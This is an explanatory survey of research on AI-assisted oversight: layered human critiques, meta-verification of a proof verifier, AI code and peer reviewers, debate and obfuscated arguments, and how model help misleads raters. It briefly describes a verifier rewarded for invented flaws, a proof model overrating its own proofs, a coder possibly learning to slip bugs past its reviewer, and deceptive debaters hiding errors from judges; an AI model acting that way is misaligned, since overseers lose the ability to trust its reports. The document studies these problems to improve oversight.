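Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as annotators, and used five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and chose an option themselves. At the next level, people read both answers and two critiques, then wrote a review and chose again. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question. Accuracy at each level is the share of people who chose the right option, which doesn't quite measure whether they judged the critiques correctly.

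Each review builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about five times as much work as a single answer. To control for this, the team also took majority votes among critiques, using the same total effort. The table shows the minutes one person spent at each level.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Review of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4 min) | 58.1% (17.0 min) | 60.9% (15.8 min) | 60.8% |
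| School maths | 66.3% (14.6 min) | 82.5% (14.6 min) | 90.6% (15.5 min) | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8 min) | 78.7% (13.9 min) | 84.4% (10.3 min) | 84.4% |
| Patterns in figures | 65.0% (16.7 min) | 75.0% (16.0 min) | 79.7% (15.0 min) | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% (16.3 min) | 84.4% (15.5 min) | 85.9% (12.6 min) | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but most of the rise came from the extra work. Reviews were on average 1.6 points more accurate than votes among critiques, a difference of one question in 64. They were also 3 to 9 points more accurate than the most common choice across all lower levels, so people did more than follow the majority.

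The times modestly support the claim that reviewing is easier. People reviewed critiques of Chinese reading answers much faster than they answered the questions, but for maths, reviewing took slightly longer than answering. The whole process also takes far longer than the final review. For one maths question, two answers, two critiques and a review took about 74 minutes of work, so the process saves people time only if models write the answers and critiques.

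The team added a third level of criticism on two of the tests. Accuracy rose to 67.2% on English reading and 93.8% on maths, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best votes that took the same effort. These leads are only two or three questions. With 64 questions, a score near 61% has a standard error of about six points, so the leads could easily be due to chance.

### People reviewing models

In the next experiment, models wrote everything except the last step. The questions were harder, taken from the end of school maths papers and from an exam for English majors. The models were the 7 and 72 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and both did better on these questions than the people. The table shows how often people chose the right option, depending on what they had read.

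| Test and model | Question only | Two answers | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques raised accuracy further in three of the four settings, but adding reviews of those critiques lowered it in three. If each setting had 64 questions, as the percentages suggest, critiques added six correct choices in total and reviews reduced the total by one. On maths, people took 21 to 25 minutes per question with or without critiques, but 17 with the smaller model's reviews.

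More encouragingly, people usually improved on what they read. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, they chose the right option more often than the model had at the level just below. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can oversee a model that outperforms them. But the experiment did not compare the extra levels with votes that took the same effort, so it does not show that those levels were the best use of the raters' time.

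Models did poorly when they carried out every step themselves. Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, critiqued pairs of its own answers to questions that it often got wrong. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the model chose the right option in 56% of cases at the first level of critique and 52% at the third. Extra levels of critique did not help when both answers were wrong. The model found the right option in 1.1% of those cases at the first level and 1.3% at the third. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, the two models tested in detail, are both small and date from 2024.

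### A second check on a proof verifier

Models can be better reviewers if developers train them for it. At DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a mathematical proof, list its problems and give it a score. A complete proof should score 1, a proof with minor errors 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0. If the experts' score was s and the verifier's was s′, the verifier received a reward of

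1 − |s′ − s|

This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems, so a verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if it invented every problem on the list.

The team therefore added what they call meta-verification. Experts rated a sample of the verifier's reports at 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the problems existed and justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these ratings. Its rating, m, then entered the verifier's reward:

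m × (1 − |s′ − s|)

A right score supported by nothing but hallucinated flaws now earns 0 if the meta-verifier notices.

The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these ratings and the verifier had trained on its judgements, so some of the rise may reflect faults that the meta-verifier misses. Better reasons did not lead to better verdicts here, although they had for the judges that Li and colleagues trained. They still help anyone who has to act on the reports, including a model that must repair the proof.

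A second check also makes it practical to read a proof many times. Suppose a verifier has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a bad proof and a 10% chance of inventing one in a good proof. Over 16 independent readings, it has a 97% chance of reporting the real flaw at least once, but also an 81% chance of reporting at least one invented flaw in the good proof. Now suppose the meta-verifier accepts 90% of real flaws and 10% of invented ones, and a proof fails only if at least two readings produce an accepted flaw. The bad proof then fails 81% of the time and the good one about 1% of the time. Real readings are not independent, so the benefit would be smaller.

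Shao and colleagues used a rule of this kind to label new proofs, and in the last two rounds of training it replaced human labelling entirely. They say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. They also say that checking reported problems is easier than finding them, and that models need fewer examples to learn to check.

When the team prompted the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed, the model receives nothing for rating it correct and up to 0.24 for accurately describing the flaws.

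The finished system ran a long search using its own verification, and human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When it failed, it could usually identify real problems in its proof. This is good evidence that trained self-checking works in mathematics, but it does not show how much meta-verification contributed compared with the rest of the training.

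### How often critiques are right

The value of a second critic depends on how often the first is wrong. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) measured this for critiques of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. The agents dealt with customers of a simulated shop or analysed data by writing code. Language models examined each step and explained any error they found, and three experienced data scientists judged 1,131 of these critiques.

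| Critic | Critiques | Correct | Right step, poor reasoning | No error in that step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Only about half of the critiques were fully correct. More reasoning cut GPT-OSS's false alarms from 187 to 68 and raised its correct critiques from 157 to 250. Qwen3 was about as precise as the higher-reasoning version of GPT-OSS but made only 148 correct critiques. Nobody looked for errors that all the critics had missed, so these figures measure precision but are only weak evidence about recall.

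The critics were at a disadvantage because they saw only the steps up to the one they were judging, while the people saw how the whole task turned out. The critics were also instructed to report any inefficiency, which may have encouraged false alarms. Even with the errors marked and the whole record available, people needed 20 to 30 minutes to go through each task.

Critiques that pick the right step but give a poor reason are a particular problem, because a rater who confirms that the step is wrong may accept the explanation too. A second critic has to test the explanation itself, and *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at this than at judging conclusions.

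One test contained programs, each with an argument about whether the program was correct. The best model could nearly always tell whether the argument had reached the right conclusion, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It identified what was wrong with a flawed argument 76.8% of the time, but only 40.1% of the time when the argument reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. Human experts identified the flaws less often, at 59.6% and 26.4% respectively.

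The gap may exist because a reviewer can judge an argument's conclusion by examining the program alone. If the conclusion is right, the reviewer has to follow the reasoning to find a flaw. The low scores may overstate the difficulty, though. Another language model judged whether each explanation matched an expert's, and Recchia and colleagues suggest that even skilled programmers may disagree about what is wrong with such an argument. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

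Models did better at finding errors in the answers themselves, at least in some subjects. On medical questions, the best model named the same error as the experts in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best model did so in 69% of flawed solutions.

### What faulty critiques do in training

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such faults matter when a model learns from critiques. A model wrote detailed video captions, trained people critiqued them, and the model used the critiques to revise the captions. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the captions and critiques to write captions, critique them and pick the better of two.

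For comparison, another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, rewrote the critiques to make them inaccurate, unconstructive or incomplete. If a critique said that a man was wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version said he was wearing blue, and the unconstructive version said only that he was not wearing white. Incomplete versions left out a needed correction.

| Critiques used in training | Better caption chosen |
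|---|---|
| Human critiques, checked by a second person | 89.8% |
| Human critiques, unchecked | 73.1% |
| Checked critiques made unconstructive | 67.2% |
| Checked critiques made incomplete | 56.6% |
| Checked critiques made inaccurate | 47.1% |
| Critiques by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 62.0% |

Training on inaccurate critiques left the model no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The three kinds of damage may rank differently elsewhere, because one changed detail and one missing correction are not equal amounts of damage.

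The gap between the top two rows is the best evidence in this group of studies that reviewing critiques can help. The second person checked every critique and every revised caption and corrected any errors. That person earned a bonus for valid corrections, while the first earned a bonus if there was nothing to correct. But the test captions had passed through the same review, so the model trained on checked critiques may have gained partly by learning the reviewers' habits. The reviewers were also carefully chosen experts who could watch the video, so they did not have to rely on the critique to know what the video showed.

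### False arguments with no obvious weak step

All these checks assume that a critic can point to a flaw, but some false arguments may have flaws that nobody can point to. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which one person defended the right answer to a physics question and another defended a wrong one in front of a judge. Barnes and Christiano found that the dishonest side could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

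Such an argument has many steps, and only a few are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps from a different line of reasoning, but neither debater knows which steps are false. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then does the same with further claims.

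Barnes and Christiano's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test can prove that it is a product of smaller primes without finding them. A dishonest debater who denies this picks some number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also factor the number, and nobody is known to have done that. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might learn to distrust this trick, but their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

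Adding a second critic does not solve the problem when the first can only object that some step in a long argument must be wrong. The second can truthfully reply that the objection identifies no flaw, and the rater might read the same exchange if the argument were sound and the first critic mistaken. The rater must therefore either accept such objections and reject many good long arguments, or dismiss them and approve the false ones.

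Checking a few steps at random is not much use either. If one step in a 100-step argument is false, checking ten finds it only 10% of the time. Small doubts about each step also add up over a long argument. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped, about 30 claims covered less than half of the structure. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between 96% and almost 100% certainty.

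The objection matters less for short answers. A rater can check a whole summary against its source, and the DeepSeek system could read each complete proof 64 times. Barnes and Christiano accept that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it would fail only if it contained many flaws. But they think many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives one reason, which is that a computation that is short for an AI system may become far too long to write out when every step has to be simple enough for a person to judge.

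Debate is one attempt to handle such long arguments. Two models defend opposing answers and criticise each other, and they can narrow their dispute to a single step for a person to judge. Each gains by exposing the other's mistakes, whereas a lone critic might have no reason to. Recchia and colleagues cite early experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one model defend a randomly assigned answer. Wen and colleagues note, however, that a broader evaluation found limited benefits. To stop debaters from changing their arguments midway, Barnes and Christiano let each one question a saved copy of the other that did not know which part of the argument was now in dispute. This catches evasive answers, but a debater that does not know where the error in its argument is can still answer every question consistently. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras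 proposed prover-estimator debate, which is designed to avoid obfuscation. Their result is theoretical and does not show how well the method would work with real models and judges.

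## Critics in code review and scientific peer review

While researchers work on arguments too long for anyone to check, some software teams and scientific conferences already use simpler AI critics. These add to the usual review, in which people look for faults in one another's work before accepting it. The people who receive the critiques have other work to do and can ignore them, and in most cases nobody knows how many flaws there were to find.

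### A reviewer for every change at OpenAI

A programmer who wants to change a shared codebase usually opens a pull request, which lets colleagues comment on the proposed change before it takes effect. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described a critic, part of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, that reviews every pull request inside the company. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

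Most earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change can look right by itself and break something elsewhere. If a function starts returning a time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the bug is in any other file that still treats the value as seconds. The Codex reviewer can open that file because it has access to all the project's code. It can also run code to check a suspected bug before reporting it.

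The team had people judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it also had the repository and could run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. CriticGPT's search setting raised recall only by lowering precision, whereas access to the repository and code execution improved both. The team reports the effect of these two additions together, so it is unclear how much running the code adds.

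### Deciding which comments to make

A critic that suspects a bug still has to decide whether to mention it. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further damage a wrong one does. Suppose that a bug would cost 60 minutes later, checking the comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value is

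60p − 10 − 5(1 − p) = 65p − 15

The comment is worth making if p, the probability that it is correct, is above 15/65, or about 23%. If the problem would waste only 5 minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct is not worth making, because checking it takes longer than the time it would save. The team's example is a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

For a bug that would waste 1,000 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.5%. Applied to each comment separately, the formula therefore supports reporting possible disastrous bugs even when they are unlikely. Yet the team accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. A programmer who has checked fifty false alarms may ignore the next comment even if it is right. This harm is easy to leave out when estimating the damage from a single false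 alarm.

Programmers can adjust the balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. When a critic's verdicts serve as a reward for training a model to write code, OpenAI prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates false alarms, since no person has to read them. It trains the reviewer for human readers separately, partly because a model optimised too heavily to satisfy an oversensitive critic may learn to write overly cautious code.

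### What a changed line of code proves

When the reviewer comments on a pull request, the author changes the code in response 52.7% of the time, often with help from Codex. More than 80% of people's reactions to its comments are positive.

The 52.7% figure does not measure precision. A programmer may make a harmless change because this takes less time than working out whether the comment is right, especially if Codex writes the new code. Another may agree that a bug is real but leave it for later. Trębacz said in a talk on the project that she had more than once thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. Someone with less time would have dismissed it, and the correct comment would have counted as a failure.

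The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found this hard, because they had not written the code and did not have to maintain it. Confirming a reported flaw is evidently not always quick. A claim about a large codebase may depend on how several distant parts work together. If checking takes an hour, then by the team's formula even a comment that is certain to be correct is worth making only when the bug would waste more than an hour.

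OpenAI could measure the benefit more directly by withholding a random half of the comments and comparing how many bugs people later had to fix in each half. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes needed bug fixes afterwards, but give no figures, and improvements in the models that write the code could also explain the drop.

This system is also a large-scale case of self-critique, since the same underlying model writes and reviews code. It comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. The team concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But these percentages cover only the comments it makes, so authors could accept its comments just as often even if it missed many of its own errors.

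In a separate test of recall, the team gathered problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation the new reviewer could use to find them. With a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. However, recall was consistently higher on code written by people, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. This is some evidence that a model is worse at checking its own kind of code, although the two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty. The test could not include bugs that both the earlier reviewer and the people had missed.

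Trębacz warned that people at OpenAI were already starting to rely on the review as verification, and that they might take a thumbs-up to mean that the code is safe to deploy. A thumbs-up does not guarantee this, particularly because the team deliberately lowered the reviewer's recall. She also said the model might learn to write code with problems that its reviewer misses. The team monitors how many problems get past the reviewer, and she said this had not been a prominent issue so far.

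### AI reviewers in open-source projects

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied OpenAI's reviewer from outside the company, along with those of Copilot and Cursor. They collected 54,713 comments on 341 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or reported fixing the problem. By that measure, about 71% were useful.

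Other researchers used different measures and got much less favourable results. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by another reviewer, CodeRabbit, and developers' responses to them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviewers across 300 projects and checked whether their suggested code was added to the codebase.

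| Source and reviewer | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues; Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A person marked the comment resolved or reported a fix | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues; Codex | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*; CodeRabbit | The developer's response accepted the comment | 36.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues; AI reviewers | The suggested code entered the codebase | 16.6% |
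| Zhong and colleagues; human reviewers | The suggested code entered the codebase | 56.5% |

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what was measured. GitHub lets people mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, so the highest figure includes an unknown number of dismissed comments. The CodeRabbit figure covers only comments that got a response, and most unwelcome comments get none. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the study by Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,056 received a reply.

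The last two rows give the most informative comparison because they use the same measure. But a human reviewer can often block a change until the author complies, and ignoring a colleague is more awkward than ignoring a program. Some of the 40-point gap may therefore reflect the reviewer's authority and the author's manners rather than the quality of the suggestions. The data also end in November 2025, so they don't cover the stronger models of 2026.

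Developers' stated reasons for leaving comments unresolved suggest that the quality of the comments matters too. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the code's author had made the choice deliberately. Access to the repository does not solve the second problem, because the code may not show what its author intended. Developers rejected 56.3% of the CodeRabbit comments, many of them as false alarms, repetitions or requests outside the purpose of the change. CodeRabbit focused on whether the code works rather than on how easy it will be to maintain, but its comments on whether the code works were more likely to be invalid.

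The best predictor of whether someone would resolve a comment was whether it included replacement code they could use directly. Long and complicated comments were resolved less often. Ready-made code makes a comment easier to accept, but it does not make the criticism more likely to be true.

Accepting a suggestion may not improve the code. Zhong and colleagues measured properties such as code length and complexity before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. Both increased significantly more with suggestions from AI reviewers than with those from people. Longer code is harder to read and maintain, but it is not necessarily worse, since adding a missing safety check also adds lines.

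### Planted flaws in reports of clinical trials

A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California used planted flaws to measure recall on scientific papers. The team gave 15 language models the task that 607 human reviewers had faced in a study published in 2008, according to the Polish technology site GeekWeek. None of the models had special training in assessing medical papers.

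The organisers of the earlier study had added mistakes to three reports of clinical trials, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, there were nine major errors and five minor ones. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, or roughly 30%. The preprint from Rust's team, published in October 2026, puts the human detection rate at 27%, perhaps because it also counts the minor errors.

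The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors in the same papers, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half. The models averaged between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

A model might have memorised the original papers and noticed what had changed. The team therefore planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of which had appeared after the models' training ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score rose to 99%, which makes memorisation of the papers an unlikely explanation. But the new papers contained the same 14 types of error as the old ones, and descriptions of the 2008 study have long been public. Models that had learned which types of error such experiments use would have had an advantage in both tests.

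The comparison with people is much less fair than it looks from the percentages. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and they did not know that any had been planted. A reviewer's usual job is to advise an editor on whether to publish. Someone who noticed that the trial had not assigned patients at random could do that job well by recommending rejection and reading no further. If they reported no other major error, they would score one out of nine, or 11%. A model can list every error it finds with almost no extra work. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist quoted by GeekWeek, calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model will not stop looking.

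The models' training data also includes reporting standards that have become common since 2008. A fairer test would be to pay present-day reviewers to list every flaw in the same papers, using the same instructions. This would probably narrow the gap, though nobody knows by how much. It might not reverse the gap, since paid programmers looking for bugs still found far fewer of the planted ones than CriticGPT did.

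In *Large language models found methodological errors in clinical trials better than people* (Gomenyuk, 2026), language models also marked the reviews. Fable 5 and Opus 5 compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who had written it. Anthropic makes both of these models and the top-scoring one. A fixed key leaves little room for favouritism, but a lenient judge could still accept a vague complaint as a description of the planted flaw.

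The models also reported problems in 14–29% of cases when the team gave them control papers with no planted errors. GeekWeek does not specify whether a case is a whole paper or a check for one of the 14 error types. If it is a single check, a sound paper would attract two to four unfounded complaints on average, and an editor would have much more work than if it is a whole paper.

Some of those reports may have been correct, because published papers can have flaws. The models reported problems in unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often that the conclusions went further than the results justified. Experts would have to judge each complaint to know how many were real. It is also harder to settle whether a conclusion is too strong than whether a paper explains how it assigned patients to treatments.

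Rust argues that leaving the review of medical research to humans alone is becoming dangerous and unethical, and says he will no longer review papers without AI. Gomenyuk would treat the models more like a spelling checker than a reviewer, noting that a mistake in a paper does not always mean the study was flawed. The results support using a critic, as Rust does, provided that someone checks its complaints. They are much weaker evidence for other fields, because reports of clinical trials follow strict rules about what they must contain, which a critic can work through much like a checklist.

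### Comparing whole reviews

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve their drafts before submission. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews from the same instructions the experts received (Turner, 2026, *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*). Three former journal editors, who did not know that AI had written one review in each pair, preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

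The AI reviews also made about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers, which could not be inferred from the editors' preference alone. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers compared reviews of similar length or rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style. These results are stronger evidence than the comparison with 2008, because the experts were paid to write thorough reviews. But they concern how to improve a paper, and King and Worthington do not claim that AI should decide what gets published.

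Other comparisons of AI and human reviewers have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one in which human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. Differences in the model, the instructions and the human reviewers' effort could each explain the disagreement.

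Authors can also use a critic before they submit. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Of these, 35% said Google's tool for checking drafts had found errors, and 31% said they had run further experiments because of its feedback. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official prompt, so that authors can respond to an AI review before they submit, while editors run a second review with a private prompt. If both reviews use the same model, however, the second is likely to miss many of the flaws that the first missed.

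### A trial with 20,000 draft reviews

Better critiques should lead to better decisions, but none of these comparisons tested whether they do. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, came closer with a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Their AI critic commented on human reviewers' draft critiques instead of looking for flaws in the papers.

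The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of each paper's reviews were eligible for feedback. This produced 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 controls. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the conference organisers could see. Reviewers could revise their text or ignore the comments.

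Five copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the feedback. Two drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed mistakes and nitpicks, and a fifth formatted the rest. The system ran automatic quality tests before posting anything. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks in the reviews. One reviewer had asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed out that the paper appeared to give results for one version of that model, and the reviewer changed the question to one about a newer version and a particular dataset.

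Such corrections were rare. The system could report a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage, so most of its comments asked reviewers to be more specific. Like the Codex reviewer's developers, Thakkar and colleagues chose to miss problems rather than risk false alarms. The rule kept hallucinated flaws out of the feedback, but it also excluded many comments that could have corrected a mistaken review.

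Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of the controls. The comparison is slightly uneven because the system posted no feedback on 2,692 selected reviews that it rated good enough already. Even assuming that none of those were revised, the share for all selected reviews is 22.4%, so the feedback clearly caused many of the revisions.

In a blind comparison of 100 reviews, two AI researchers preferred the revised version to the original in 89 cases. All 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the comments they received. Across the whole trial, reviewers adopted fewer than one comment in five, based on a language model's comparison of the drafts. The 89% therefore applies only to reviewers who took most of the advice, which most reviewers did not do. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer, which may have made them look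 more informative.

In one published example, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on too few kinds of visual task. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The revised review is more useful to the authors than the original complaint, but it does not show that the reviewer understood the paper any better.

The effects became smaller at each step towards the final decision:

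| Outcome | Selected for feedback | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in the review's length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Average length of the authors' response | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The last row compares papers with at least one selected review to papers with none. The 1.5-point difference was not statistically significant. With roughly 7,700 papers in one group and 3,850 in the other, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the trial is compatible with no effect or with a rise of about three points. The average change in reviewers' scores before the authors responded also did not differ significantly.

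Even a precise estimate of the acceptance rate would not show whether the decisions were better. If clearer reviews led the conference to accept ten strong papers it would otherwise have rejected, and to reject ten weak ones it would otherwise have accepted, the rate would stay the same. To detect such an improvement, Thakkar and colleagues would have needed an independent judgement of which papers deserved acceptance.

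## When assistance makes raters miss more errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people working alone with people who had help from a language model. It used questions with known answers, whereas the conference trial had no known right decisions to check against. The help barely changed overall accuracy. But on the questions the model got wrong, where a human check matters most, people with help were right much less often than people working alone.

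Earlier work was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people alone.

### Candidate answers and half-finished tasks

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions from eight datasets, choosing tasks on which both people and models make mistakes. For some questions, raters judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. For others, they chose the better of two chatbot replies, solved a puzzle or answered a factual question. Three raters answered each question without help, three with one kind of help and three with another. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements, and the team took the most common answer in each group of three.

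For one kind of help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a list of up to three candidate answers, with a short reason for each. The team randomised the order and left out the model's confidence to discourage raters from simply picking its top answer.

For the other kind, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones. It answered each one several times and filled in the answer if its attempts mostly agreed. The rater could change these answers and had to supply the missing ones. The model then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

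| Kind of help | All questions | Questions the model got right | Questions the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Partly completed task (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

### How the average hides the loss

Sonnet by itself was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%. With its candidate answers, raters gained 7.3 points on the larger share and lost 16.1 on the smaller one:

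0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

Raters' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%, when they saw Sonnet's candidate answers. But on the roughly 1,370 questions Sonnet got wrong, unaided raters answered about 500 correctly, compared with about 280 for raters who had its help. A developer who saw only the overall figures would miss this difference.

Raters did better on average with the partly completed tasks, because the gain where Gemini was right outweighed the loss where it was wrong. But the tasks also reduced how much raters could improve on the model's own answers. Someone who always knew whether to trust Gemini or the unaided raters would be right on 76.6% of the questions. The reported figures imply that with aided raters this maximum falls to about 71%. For Sonnet, it falls from 78.0% to about 72%.

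Nobody has such perfect knowledge, so the ceiling overstates the practical loss. The team tested rules for choosing between the human answer and the model's across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of rater. On average, the best rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever source was better overall. Still, a better rule can only use corrections that raters make. A second model may be a poor substitute for a human rater, because Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with those of unaided people.

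On detailed, unsafe plans that the robot should have refused, unaided raters gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with partly completed tasks. It rose on safe plans, so the help made raters more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

### What steered the raters

Sometimes Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who picked a listed candidate in these cases, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about chatbot replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random picks would have been right about half the time. Some of these raters would have made the same mistake without assistance. Any influence from the list probably came from the reasons given for the candidates, because their order was random and the model's confidence was hidden.

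In one example, a user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched "my demographic trend". The chatbot chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When the user asked it to state their gender, it replied that it had no such information. All three unaided raters correctly called this reply deceptive. The list that Sonnet showed the aided raters favoured the answer that the reply was truthful, but it also included the correct answer, with a reason that pointed to the chatbot's earlier assumption. Two of the three aided raters still chose the wrong answer.

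The partly completed tasks often left raters with little to contribute. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Raters mostly reviewed the model's work, although the design was meant to use their judgement where the model's confidence was low.

Partial answers can also mislead raters when the model's final answer is right. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after one unnamed Dane and 60 years after another. Gemini correctly answered Nicolas Winding Refn, but the aided raters saw only the smaller questions, with some facts filled in. Each started from a different fact and arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found Refn. The team chose these examples from cases where help had changed raters' answers the most, so they don't show how often help fails.

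### How far the result reaches

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. But a less skilled group should do worse whether the model was right or wrong, and aided raters did worse only when it was wrong and better when it was right. Individual raters also did worse when the model was wrong, so the loss did not come from combining raters' votes.

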